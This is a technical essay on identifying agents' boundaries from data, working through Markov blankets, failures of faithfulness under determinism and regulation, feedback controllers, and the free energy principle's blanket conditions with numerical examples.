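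Agents usually consist of several columns, so identifying them requires blankets for groups of variables. *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) shows that the union of the members' blankets, minus the members themselves, is a blanket for the group if a local form of Intersection holds. Without that condition, the construction can fail, as it does for the group {S, E} in the copy system. {E} is a blanket for S, and {S} is a blanket for E, so removing S and E from the union leaves the empty set. The group then appears to be isolated from everything else, although it shares a full bit with S'.

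### Measuring the influence of a duplicate

One might hope to choose between {S} and {E} by measuring how strongly each column influences S'. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, prove that no reasonable measure can do this from the table. They ask for four properties:

1. The strength of an influence can be calculated from the distribution of the observed variables.
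2. If the target has a unique boundary and the column is outside it, the strength is zero.
3. If the target has a unique boundary and the column is inside it, the strength is at least the information that the column adds to the rest of the boundary.
4. A tiny change in the distribution cannot make the strength jump.

No measure has all four properties when a column belongs to some of the target's boundaries but not all of them. If the recording of E is occasionally wrong, S predicts S' better than E does, so {S} is the only boundary and the strength of S must be at least 1 bit. If the recording of S is occasionally wrong instead, {E} is the only boundary and the strength of S must be zero. As the errors become rarer, both distributions approach the copy system, where the strength of S would have to be both zero and at least 1 bit.

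The theorem no longer applies if an experimenter gives up the first property. Switching off the lamp changes S', but switching off the pilot light does not.

Wang and Wang also give a test for the problem. They call a column *essential* if the target still depends on it when all the other columns are known. The essential columns are exactly those that belong to every boundary, and the boundary is unique if and only if the essential columns themselves form a boundary. In the parity system, both S and E are essential for S', so {S, E} is the only boundary. In the copy system, neither is essential and the empty set is not a boundary, so there must be more than one boundary.

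Testing this definition directly means conditioning on nearly the whole table, which weakens the tests. A weak test can miss a real dependence and make an essential column look like a duplicate. Wang and Wang's preferred algorithm finds one boundary, removes each of its members from the table in turn, and looks for a replacement boundary among the remaining columns. If the original boundary adds no information beyond a replacement, there are at least two boundaries. In their simulations with ten candidate columns, the algorithm worked well with either a backward search or a method related to IAMB when Composition held. When two columns mattered only through their parity, the backward search did much better.

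### A true connection deleted

Determinism can also make an algorithm remove real connections from a causal graph. Suppose a heating dial X has four equally likely settings, and the heater Y is on for the upper two. The room Z is warm when the heater is on and cold when it is off, except one time in ten. The true graph is X → Y → Z, and Y = f(X). The PC algorithm starts with all three possible connections and proceeds as follows.

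1. Every pair of variables is dependent, so PC keeps all three connections for now.
2. Given the heater, the dial adds nothing about the room. PC correctly deletes X–Z.
3. Given the dial, the heater's state is constant, and a constant is independent of everything. PC deletes Y–Z, which is a real connection.

The output connects the dial to the heater but leaves the room unconnected, although the room shares 0.531 bits with each of them. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) describe the same deletion of both of the room's links in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*. Faithfulness has been proved to hold almost always for randomly drawn probabilities, but *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) points out that this proof gives little assurance here, because deterministic variables are common in practice and all their probabilities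 are 0 or 1.

A natural repair is to ignore an independence if the conditioning set determines one of the two variables. This works for the dial. When the heater (Y) is on, the dial (X) still has two possible settings, so it is informative that the room (Z) doesn't depend on which is chosen. The independence of Y and Z given X follows from Y = f(X) alone, so the repair ignores it. PC would then delete X–Z and keep Y–Z. But the repair still favours one explanation over another that fits equally well, because a room that responded directly to whether the dial was in its upper half would produce the same table.

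If f is invertible, even this asymmetry disappears. For example, if the dial has only two settings, off and on, the dial and the heater determine each other, so the repaired algorithm ignores both independences and keeps all three connections. We cannot tell from the table whether the room responds to the heater or to the dial.

When X and Y are deterministically related, observations usually cannot show which causes the other. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, note that this is the case in a linear model of two variables. Curved relations sometimes give a clue, which *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) uses. If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Y = X², the values of Y cluster near zero, where the curve is flat. If Y were the cause, this match between its distribution and the shape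 of the curve would be a coincidence. A fair bit and its copy give no such clue, because the copy is also a fair bit.

### Anything that fixes a variable is a blanket for it

The false independence in step 3 is an instance of a general rule. For any target T, any set of columns M and any other column W,

$$I(T;W \mid M) \le H(T \mid M)$$

If M fixes the value of T, the right-hand side is zero, so T is independent of everything else given M. Any set that determines T is therefore a Markov blanket for T, regardless of where its members are or what they do. For example, height and weight form a blanket for body mass index, but height and body mass index also form a blanket for weight. An exact log of a robot's internal state, kept on a server in another country, is a blanket for that state, and is also a Markov boundary if it occupies a single column.

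A definition that treats every Markov boundary as a physical edge would accept the server as the robot's edge. The definition is wrong, because the server fully satisfies it but does not separate the robot from anything.

Jiang and colleagues found a geometric version of this problem in embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that machine-learning models use to represent words. They treat two words as independent given a set of others if the two words' vectors are at right angles after subtracting from each the part that the set can account for. Embeddings usually have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so a combination of other words' vectors can often reproduce a word's vector exactly. In three dimensions, any three vectors that do not lie in one plane would be a blanket for every other word. Jiang and colleagues therefore require only that the remainders have zero similarity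 on average. By this looser standard, "purple" and "vegetable" come close to being a boundary for "eggplant".

### Does noise solve the problem?

Real measurements contain errors, and real copies are rarely perfect. If every combination of values sometimes occurs, Intersection holds and the boundary is unique. One could therefore argue that the copy system matters only in theory.

To test this reply, let X be a fair bit, Y a copy of X with 1 per cent errors, and T a copy of X with 10 per cent errors. T depends on Y only through X, so I(T;Y|X) = 0 and {X} is the unique boundary of T. T and Y disagree 10.8 per cent of the time, so

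$$I(T;X \mid Y) = I(T;X) - I(T;Y) = 0.5310 - 0.5061 = 0.0249 \text{ bits}$$

The false boundary {Y} therefore misses less than 5 per cent of the available information about T. All the evidence against it comes from the one row in a hundred where X and Y disagree. In those rows T matches X 90 per cent of the time, whereas it would match X only 10.8 per cent of the time if {Y} were the boundary. A few such rows are enough to reject {Y}, but collecting them takes a much larger sample. If the 10.8 per cent is known, a test on these rows at the 5 per cent level needs about 450 rows in total to reject {Y} 90 per cent of the time. The total needed is inversely proportional to the rate at which X and Y disagree.

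| Error rate of the copy Y | Information X adds to Y (bits) | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0249 | 450 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025 | 4,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00025 | 45,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 4.5 million |

Adding noise to an exact copy of a variable reduces the definition's two answers to one, but a search can easily miss it. Other near-violations of faithfulness are just as easy to miss. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) gives a system in which PC usually misses a true effect of 0.04 even with 10,000 samples, and the resulting graph shows no sign of the mistake.

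A more serious problem is that noise may single out the wrong boundary. Wang and Wang prove that if a target has several boundaries, slight noise on every column outside one of them makes that one unique. Suppose the sensor that records X is wrong 1 per cent of the time, while Y is an exact copy of the true X. The calculation is the same with the columns exchanged, so {Y} is now the unique boundary because it is recorded more accurately, even though Y has no influence on T. Collecting more rows only strengthens the evidence for the wrong column.

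### Methods that expect determinism

Recent methods look for deterministic relations before drawing the graph. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called DGES. It first finds *minimal deterministic clusters*, the smallest sets of variables in which some members determine another, such as height, weight and body mass index. It then builds a graph step by step, ignoring any independence that arises only because the conditioning set determines a variable. This leaves some superfluous connections, so DGES ends with an exhaustive search around the clusters for the graph with the fewest connections that still satisfies the causal Markov condition.

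Li and colleagues prove that DGES finds the right connections between a cluster and the variables outside it, except for directions that the data cannot determine, if two conditions hold. The sparsest graph must be unique, and the number of direct causes that each outside variable has in the cluster must be smaller than the size of the cluster minus one. For example, body mass index, weight and height form a cluster of three, so the guarantee can cover an illness that depends on body mass index alone. It does not cover an illness that depends on both body mass index and weight, because any two members of the cluster determine the third. A pair of duplicates is a cluster of two, so the guarantee does not apply if an outside variable has even one direct cause in the pair.

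Their test used 3,000 US census records that included annual income and an adjusted income, which was the annual income multiplied by a constant. PC connected the two incomes only to each other. DGES also connected them to age, sex and occupation, which is more plausible. But it attached age and sex to the adjusted income and occupation to the unadjusted one, and nothing in the data could justify that split, because the two incomes differ only by a constant factor.

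Yang and colleagues trace each variable in a linear system back to independent outside sources, which is possible if, for example, the sources are not Gaussian. Their model allows some deterministic relations but not exact copies, because it requires every effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks.

Another option is to merge the duplicates into a single variable with several components. In an example from *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), PC loses every connection between a two-part variable and its effect when it tests the parts separately, but keeps the connection when it tests them together. Merging helps when both duplicates clearly belong to the same thing. But one copy may be inside an agent's boundary and the other outside, as with the lamp and its pilot light, and merging them puts both on the same side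 before the search for the boundary begins.

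## Cancelling influences and good regulators

Contraceptive pills can affect the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein, in two opposite ways. They can raise it by putting a clotting chemical into the blood, and they lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis exactly as often as women who don't. Hesslow described this case in 1976, and *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) uses it as a running example.

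In a linear version, let X be taking the pill, Z pregnancy and Y thrombosis:

$$Z = bX + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = aX + cZ + \text{noise}$$

The total effect of X on Y is a + bc. When a = −bc, the paths cancel and faithfulness fails, as in the earlier example with b = 2, c = 3 and a = −6. Such a balance would be a coincidence in the pill example, but a regulator that works well produces it.

### The regulator system

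Suppose a heating controller measures the weather and adjusts the heat to compensate. The disturbance D is the push that the weather gives to a room's temperature, the action A is the push that the heating gives, and the regulated variable V is the room's deviation from its target temperature:

$$A = -gD + M, \qquad V = D + A + N$$

D, M and N are independent standard normal variables. M is the error in the heating's response, and N covers everything else that affects the room, such as people opening windows. The gain g sets how strongly the heating responds. Substituting A into the second equation gives

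$$V = (1-g)D + M + N$$

The variance of V is (1 − g)² + 2, which falls from 3 when the heating does not respond to the weather (g = 0) to a minimum of 2 at g = 1. At this best setting, D drops out of the equation, so D and V are independent. The weather still acts on the room, but its direct effect of +1 and its effect of −1 through the heating cancel.

Given exact correlations at g = 1, the PC algorithm proceeds as follows.

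1. D and V have a correlation of 0, so PC deletes the connection between them.
2. D and A have a correlation of −0.71, or −0.82 given V. PC keeps the connection.
3. A and V have a correlation of 0.50, or 0.71 given D. PC keeps this connection too.
4. D and V both connect to A, and they are independent when A is left out of the analysis. Under faithfulness, A must then be a collider, so PC returns D → A ← V.

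According to this graph, the weather and the room's temperature both influence the heating, and the heating influences nothing. Anyone who trusted the graph would expect the room's temperature to stay the same with the heating off. The algorithm has removed one real connection and reversed another, the effect of the action on the variable it regulates.

### Why observation cannot expose the error

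The wrong graph fits the data perfectly. Suppose that D and V really are independent, that V has a variance of 2, and that

$$A = -D + \tfrac{1}{2}V + \text{noise of variance } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This system has the same means, variances and covariances as the regulator at g = 1. Both systems are Gaussian, so their distributions are identical, and no test can distinguish them, however many rows it uses. Zhang and Spirtes call such a failure of faithfulness *undetectable*, because the distribution is faithful to a graph other than the true one.

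They also describe a more cautious version of PC, which leaves the directions undecided when some of the sets that make two variables independent contain the middle variable and others don't. With the regulator, only the empty set makes D and V independent, so the cautious version returns the same wrong arrows with no warning.

Zhang and Spirtes prove that, if the causal Markov condition holds and the true graph has no superfluous connections, every undetectable failure involves a triangle of three variables that are all directly connected. Adding a column to the table can therefore make a failure detectable. For example, if the heating affects the room only through the temperature of a radiator, including that temperature turns the triangle into a loop of four variables. No graph is then faithful to the data, so an analyst can detect the failure, though not necessarily identify the missing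 connection.

Comparing search methods can reveal other failures. *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects* (Gupta, Childers and Lipton, 2023) shows that two ways of searching around a chosen variable depend on different parts of the faithfulness assumption, so one can succeed where the other fails. But any method that uses only independences and assumes faithfulness will accept D → A ← V here.

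Two kinds of extra information do help. One is the order of events. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that faithfulness isn't needed in a three-variable linear system if the order is known. If the order is D, A, V, regressing V on both D and A gives each a coefficient of 1. The other is the shape of the noise. In the false model, the noise term in the equation for A equals (M − N)/2, and V equals M + N. These two quantities are independent if M and N are Gaussian, but otherwise they are in general only uncorrelated, so a test for dependence beyond correlation could reject the false model.

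### Cancellation compared with synergy

At g = 1, the disturbance tells nothing about the regulated variable on its own, but it does once the action is known. Given A, the variance of D falls from 1 to ½, so V has a variance of 3/2. Once D is known as well, only the variance of N remains, which is 1. Therefore

$$I(V;D) = 0, \qquad I(V;D \mid A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2} = 0.292 \text{ bits}$$

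The lamp's button E shows the same pattern in the parity system, but the two systems differ in what the other source carries alone.

| Information about the target (bits) | Parity system, target S' | Regulator at g = 1, target V |
|---|---|---|
| First source alone | E: 0 | D: 0 |
| Second source alone | S: 0 | A: 0.208 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.5 |
| Synergy | 1 | 0.292 |

As in the parity system, one source alone carries nothing, so all decompositions without negative parts agree on the synergy.

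The 0.208 bits in A are enough for a search that adds one column at a time to succeed. With V as its target, Grow-Shrink skips D at first, adds A, and then adds D when it tests D again. It returns {D, A}, the correct Markov boundary. The false graph gives the same boundary because D is the other parent of V's child in that graph. A method that only groups variables can therefore handle exact cancellation, but a method that also needs the direction of influence between an agent and its surroundings gets that direction wrong.

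A direction-finding method at least has a warning sign in the parity system, because, as Zhang and Spirtes note, no graph over the three variables is faithful to a noisy parity rule. The pairwise dependences in a parity system also disappear only at a precise setting. If people press the lamp's button 40 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the lamp's earlier and later states share 0.029 bits of information.

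### The price of near-perfect regulation

A gain of exactly 1 is an idealisation. At any other gain, D and V are dependent, and a test can detect this with enough rows of data. The last column below gives the number of rows a test at the 5 per cent level needs to detect the dependence 80 per cent of the time.

| Gain g | Correlation of D and V | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 1,600 |
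| 0.99 | 0.0071 | 157,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.00071 | 15.7 million |

About 30 rows are enough to detect the dependence between A and V. With 200 rows at g = 0.9, the test will therefore usually detect every connection except the one between D and V, which it misses about five times in six. When it misses that connection, PC returns the same wrong graph as at g = 1.

The number of rows needed to detect the weather's effect on the room is inversely proportional to the share of V's variance that still comes from D, so detection takes more data when the regulator works better. At g = 0.9, that share is only 0.5 per cent.

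A more precise action also makes its own effect harder to detect from correlations. If the variance of M falls from 1 to 0.01 at g = 1, the correlation between A and V drops from 0.5 to 0.01, and detecting it takes about 80,000 rows. The correlation between A and D strengthens to −0.995. In a table of ordinary size, PC would connect the heating to the weather and leave the room's temperature unconnected to either. A regression that uses the known order of events would need only about 800 rows, because it measures the effect of A while holding D fixed.

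### Controllers that use feedback

The regulator system has to measure the disturbance and respond with the right gain. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, calls it a common mistake to think that control systems work this way, because a controller that did would not oppose any disturbance it failed to measure. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and corrects any difference from the set temperature, so it does not need to measure the weather.

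Kennaway's simplest example has a perceived variable P, a reference value R that the controller tries to match, an output O and a disturbance D:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R-P), \qquad P = O + D$$

The output keeps changing until the error R − P is zero. In the simulation, R was fixed at 0, the gain k was 100, and D varied smoothly over about a second, while the controller settled in about a hundredth of a second. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

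| Pair | Direct influence? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D and P | Yes | 0.043 |
| O and D | No | −0.999 |

The only strong correlation is between the two variables with no direct connection. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because neighbouring values of slow signals are nearly the same, so a long run contains fewer independent observations than its length suggests. Chance correlations between two unrelated signals of this kind had a standard deviation of 0.023.

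Kennaway claims that the pattern is robust, so that neither changing the parameters nor collecting more data would reveal the missing correlations. For O and P this follows from a theorem. With R at 0, P is proportional to the rate of change of O, and a bounded quantity x has no correlation with its own rate of change in the long run, because

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T x\,\frac{dx}{dt}\,dt = \frac{x(T)^2 - x(0)^2}{2T}$$

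which shrinks to zero as T grows. This holds for every positive k, so no parameter needs a special value.

The claim is too strong for D and P. Since D = P − O and P is uncorrelated with O, the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In Kennaway's run, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, which gives 1/23.2 = 0.043, the figure in the table. The dependence is weak but real, and a long enough run would confirm it. Doubling the gain would roughly halve the correlation, so this controller, like the regulator at g = 0.99, makes the disturbance's effect harder to detect but does not eliminate it.

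Anyone who measured O, D and P completely would notice that P is always the sum of the other two, but this is hard to detect when part of the disturbance is unmeasured. In another simulation, Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured. The correlation between P and the sum of the output and the measured disturbance fell from 1 to 0.132, because the unmeasured part varied about seven times as much as P. Delays between output and effect made little difference as long as the controller remained stable. When disturbances were much faster than the controller, other correlations changed, but O and P were still uncorrelated.

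Rapid measurements preserve some evidence because they show how O responds to P over time, but slow sampling loses it. Kennaway illustrates this with a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies randomly and both are sampled at intervals longer than the time over which the voltage is correlated with its own past values, the current and voltage readings look independent, and even the mutual information between them approaches zero.

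Kennaway also examined several methods that extend causal discovery to feedback or weaken the faithfulness requirement, and found that each makes assumptions that exclude control systems. Kennaway argues that the data in these examples are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the real one.

### How likely is cancellation?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. This rests on a theorem, which Zhang and Spirtes credit to Meek and others, that holds for any smooth probability distribution over the strengths of the causal connections. In the regulator, for example, only one value of g gives exact cancellation.

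*When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen, 2013) compares the argument to one about rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line is almost certainly irrational, yet people use rational numbers all the time because they don't pick them at random. Organisms don't get their parameters at random either. Those with poorly balanced regulation tend to die before they reproduce, so the survivors have parameters close to balance.

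Andersen's example is sea slugs in river estuaries, where salinity can change greatly between tides. The slugs can seal their bodies off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together keep the balance of salts steady. Andersen argues that internal and external salinity are therefore independent throughout the range the animals normally encounter, even though the water affects the cells in several ways.

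The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the regulation is good but inexact. The study of molluscs that Andersen quotes reports that the concentrations of both sodium and potassium in the cells fall in less salty water and rise in saltier water. Andersen anticipates this objection and answers that the inexactness makes little practical difference. Researchers who don't yet know the causal graph cannot tell an absent dependence from one smaller than their measurement error. Slow instruments have the same effect, since a process that recovers in 50 milliseconds will look undisturbed in readings taken every 500 milliseconds.

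The theorem gives little comfort about the regulator, because near-cancellation can be common even when exact cancellation has probability zero. If g is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the correlation between D and V is below 0.01 in only 1.4 per cent of systems. If selection or engineering instead leaves g normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the figure is 84 per cent. The theorem holds in both cases, but in the second it would take more than 78,000 rows to detect the dependence between D and V in most systems.

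Selection might not push the gain g so close to 1, because improving it from 0.9 to 1 reduces the variance of V only from 2.01 to 2.00, which may bring an organism little benefit. But a gain of 0.9 is enough to mislead an investigator who has a few hundred rows of data.

Near-violations are common even without selection. Uhler and colleagues generated random linear systems with connection strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1, and counted those in which at least one dependence that faithfulness requires was weaker than a given threshold. For ten variables with an average of two connections each, the results were:

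| Threshold for the correlation | Systems with a weaker dependence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | About 90 per cent |
| 0.001 | About 70 per cent |

Many of these cases come from weak connections rather than cancellations. When Uhler and colleagues repeated the experiment without weak connections, the share of near-violations fell greatly in tree-shaped graphs, where cancellation is impossible because only one path joins any two variables. The share hardly changed in graphs with many alternative paths. The exact figures depend on connection strengths being evenly spread, and a distribution with more strong connections would give fewer near-violations.

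Near-violations of faithfulness also limit what any search can guarantee. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) discusses a proof by Robins and colleagues that, under ordinary faithfulness, no sample size keeps the risk of error low for every possible system. At any sample size, some faithful system is close enough to cancellation to mislead the search. Spirtes and Zhang restore a guarantee by assuming that near-cancellations do not occur in triangles. The guarantee does not cover a regulator with a gain close to 1, because that is a near-cancellation.

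### Are agents the least safe case?

Agents that plan can produce cancellation deliberately. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, recounts an example by Steel in which a city improves its roads, expects more speeding, and hires extra police to keep deaths from rising. To save money, it aims to hire just enough officers to offset the effect of the speeding exactly. If the plan works, the road improvements have no net effect on deaths.

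Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination, and Causal Coincidences*, earlier denied that such coordinated cases are genuine counterexamples. On this view, giving a parameter a probability means treating it as a function of some variable in a larger model. For example, the number of police officers depends on the planners' decision, so the model should include that decision. Including it helps when the decision varies in the data. But if every row of the table comes from one city that has already made its choice, or from one regulator with a fixed gain, the added column is constant and the data still fit the wrong graph.

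In the 2023 paper, Weinberger instead argues that homeostasis usually works through feedback over time rather than cancelling paths, so the probability-zero argument doesn't apply to it. The main example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. A brief change in workload alters the speed a moment later, but once the engine has settled, the speed is no longer correlated with that change. A lasting change in workload does shift the speed.

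Weinberger concludes that these failures of faithfulness are widespread but harmless. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's temperature hours later, so long-run models correctly omit that connection, though short-run models can include it.

This answer works well for predicting the effects of passing disturbances, but it is less convincing as a way to find the agent. The heating affects the room's temperature in the long run, since without it the room would follow the weather. Yet in Kennaway's simulation, the correlation between the controller's output and the controlled variable disappears along with the disturbance's effect. A search based on such correlations would connect the output to the outside disturbance and leave out the controlled variable.

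Assuming faithfulness is therefore especially risky for agents that hold something steady. Agents whose goals change can be easier to find. When Kennaway let the reference value vary, the controlled variable followed it with a correlation of 0.998, although the output still had almost no correlation with the error that drove it. An investigator who recorded the reference would see that something was making the room's temperature track it. In a living organism, however, the reference is internal and may be difficult to discover, so the data may not include it.

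## The free-energy definition of a boundary

Under the free energy principle, the boundary of a thing such as a cell is a pattern in how its states and those of its surroundings vary together in the long run.

### From a law of motion to a boundary

The construction treats the world as a list x of changing quantities that follow a noisy law of motion:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \omega$$

The flow f gives the direction in which each quantity tends to move, and ω is random noise. If the share of time that the system spends in each state approaches a fixed distribution p(x), that distribution is called the steady-state density. For the temperature of a room with a thermostat, it might be a bell curve around 20 °C.

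The blanket partition sorts the quantities into external states e, sensory states s, active states a and internal states m. The sensory and active states together form the blanket. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) illustrates the partition with a bacterium, in which the surface membrane is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.

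The partition comes with two conditions. One concerns the flow, and researchers call it *sparse coupling*: the internal and external states do not influence each other directly. In the standard version, internal states also have no direct influence on sensory states, and external states have none on active states. The other condition concerns the steady-state density, in which inside and outside must be independent once the blanket is known:

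$$p(m, e \mid s, a) = p(m \mid s, a)\,p(e \mid s, a)$$

Different versions of the theory define the blanket differently. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that Friston's original 2013 paper defined it by a condition on the flow, whereas later work, including Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), defined it by a condition on the density. The monograph also claimed that sparse coupling leads to conditional independence, and most of the later dispute is about this claim.

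The definition is used to interpret internal states as making inferences about external states. Each blanket state has a corresponding average internal state and probability distribution over external states. If different blanket states have different average internal states, each average can represent one of these distributions, as if it encoded a belief about the outside. Friston and colleagues accept that this interpretation holds only on average, not for the internal states at a given moment. Biehl and colleagues object that the average depends only on the blanket, so it isn't clear that the internal states, rather than the blanket, encode anything. The interpretation also presupposes a blanket, so it does not help to find one.

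### Why the absence of direct influence is not enough

In a causal graph without cycles, one can identify a blanket from the arrows. But a steady-state density describes all the quantities at a single moment, and their values at that moment still reflect past influences.

A system of three variables shows the problem. The internal state m and the external state e each relax towards zero on their own, and both push a blanket state b:

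$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -m + \omega_m, \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -e + \omega_e, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -b + m + e + \omega_b$$

The three noise terms are independent and have equal strength, set so that m and e each have a variance of 1. Neither m nor e directly influences the other, so the coupling is sparse.

At steady state, the variances and covariances stop changing. The covariance of b and m shrinks at the rate 2 cov(b,m), because both variables relax, and grows at the rate var(m), because m pushes b. These rates balance when cov(b,m) = ½, and likewise cov(b,e) = ½. The variance of b shrinks at the rate 2 var(b) and grows at the rate 4, with 2 from the noise and 2 from the pushes of m and e together, so var(b) = 2.

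The variables m and e are independent, since neither influences the other and nothing influences both. Once b is known, however,

$$\text{cov}(m,e \mid b) = 0 - \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{2} = -\frac18, \qquad \text{var}(m \mid b) = \text{var}(e \mid b) = 1 - \frac18 = \frac78$$

The partial correlation between m and e, the correlation that remains when b is known, is therefore −1/7. The blanket state b is a collider, so if b is high although m is low, e was probably high. Conditioning on the supposed blanket creates a dependence between inside and outside. The dependence is small, at 0.015 bits, and a test at the 5 per cent level would need about 380 independent snapshots to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

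Influence in the other direction also causes problems. Suppose b influences m and e with strength α, and both influence b with strength β.

| b pushes m and e (α) | m and e push b (β) | Correlation of m and e | Partial correlation given b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the second row, m and e both respond to past values of b, and the present value of b gives only partial information about those. In the last row, the coupling is symmetric and the blanket is exact, so b accounts for all of the correlation between m and e. Solving the balance equations in general shows that b separates m from e only if α and β have the same size. If their signs are opposite, the separation is trivial because all three variables are independent.

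In this family of systems, a blanket requires α and β to match, which would almost never happen if they were drawn at random from a continuous range. The usual defence of faithfulness relies on the same reasoning, so here it is an argument against expecting blankets.

### Dissipative and solenoidal flow

A general way to see what goes wrong is to split the flow into two parts. If the noise terms are independent and their strengths do not depend on the state, and if Q is constant, then

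$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x), \qquad \Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

The quantity ℑ is the surprisal, which is high for improbable states, and ∇ℑ points in the direction in which it rises fastest. The matrix Γ holds the strengths of the noise. The term −Γ∇ℑ is the *dissipative* flow, which carries the system towards more probable states and balances the spreading caused by the noise. The term Q∇ℑ is the *solenoidal* flow, which circulates among equally probable states, like water swirling round a bowl at a constant height. Living systems have this circulation, unlike systems at thermodynamic equilibrium.

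In a linear system the steady-state density is Gaussian. Let J be the matrix of direct influences, so that J_me is the influence of e on m, and let H be the inverse of the covariance matrix. Then

$$J = (Q - \Gamma)H$$

Two variables in a Gaussian system are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in H is zero. The intersection property holds whenever the covariance matrix is invertible, so if the entry is zero for every pair of internal and external variables, the internal variables are jointly independent of the external ones given the blanket. The blanket condition is therefore H_me = 0, whereas sparse coupling means J_me = J_em = 0.

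With equally strong noise and symmetric influences, Q is zero, so J and H have zeros in the same places and sparse coupling does guarantee a blanket. In the system where m and e push b, Q is not zero. The relevant entries are Q_mb = −1/2, H_be = −1/3 and H_me = 1/6, which gives

$$J_{me} = Q_{mb}H_{be} - H_{me} = \tfrac16 - \tfrac16 = 0$$

There is no direct influence only because a solenoidal term and a statistical dependence cancel.

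### The first exchange: 2020

Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other, using systems with one variable of each kind. In one counterexample, every variable relaxes at rate 1 and every influence that the partition allows has a strength of −2/3. The entry of H for the internal and external variables is −12/85, which corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.15 given the sensory and active variables, so the blanket condition fails even though the coupling is sparse.

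Their other counterexample has the opposite problem. Most of its influences have a strength of −1/2, but it also has weak ones of about −0.08 in the four places where the partition forbids them. Internal and external variables act on each other directly, yet they are exactly independent given the other two, so a researcher who looked only at the density would find a perfect boundary between them.

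They also examined a version of the theory that rules out most solenoidal coupling. They proved that this restriction, combined with sparse coupling, stops sensory states from directly influencing internal ones and active states from directly influencing external ones. The four kinds of state then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal, in which each kind is directly coupled only to its neighbours. Biehl and colleagues doubt that the words "sensory" and "active" still fit.

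Friston and colleagues accepted that neither condition implies the other. They answered that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and that the question is which flows do. Their general form has no solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other, but allows it within each side. For example, an eardrum can be coupled this way to the vibrating air, as can the internal and active states that generate breathing. They treat the chain as a special case that may be common where interactions are short-range, as in a simple cell.

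Systems of this form do exist. For example, take equal noise and the following influences:

| State | Rate of relaxation | Influences on it |
|---|---|---|
| External e | 0.75 | 0.25 a |
| Sensory s | 1.25 | e + 0.5 a |
| Active a | 1.25 | m + 0.5 s |
| Internal m | 0.75 | 0.25 s |

The outside (e) acts on the senses (s), the senses on the inside (m), the inside on the active state (a), and the active state on the outside. The inverse covariance matrix has 1 on its diagonal, −½ for the pairs e–s, s–a and a–m, and 0 elsewhere, so the blanket is exact. The system is also out of equilibrium, as living things are. But the strengths of these influences are constrained. For instance, with equal noise and one variable of each kind, this form requires the sensory and active states to influence each other equally strongly.

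The reply therefore makes the definition consistent but removes its original appeal. If sparse coupling had been enough, finding a physical interface, such as a cell membrane, would also have meant finding a statistical boundary. Under the revised definition, researchers have to establish the conditional independence separately.

### How rare are blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many linear systems meet both conditions. They expanded the inverse covariance in powers of the coupling strengths, assuming weak coupling. To first order, sparse coupling does give a blanket. To second order, with one variable of each kind and noise of unit strength, a remainder appears:

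$$H_{em} \approx -\tfrac14\left(c_{es}c_{ms} + c_{ea}c_{ma}\right)$$

Here c_es is how strongly the sensory state influences the external state, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. The remainder arises when the same blanket state influences both the internal and external states. It can vanish by a coincidence of parameters, or because the influences run in a one-way loop from the external state to the sensory, internal and active states and back to the external state.

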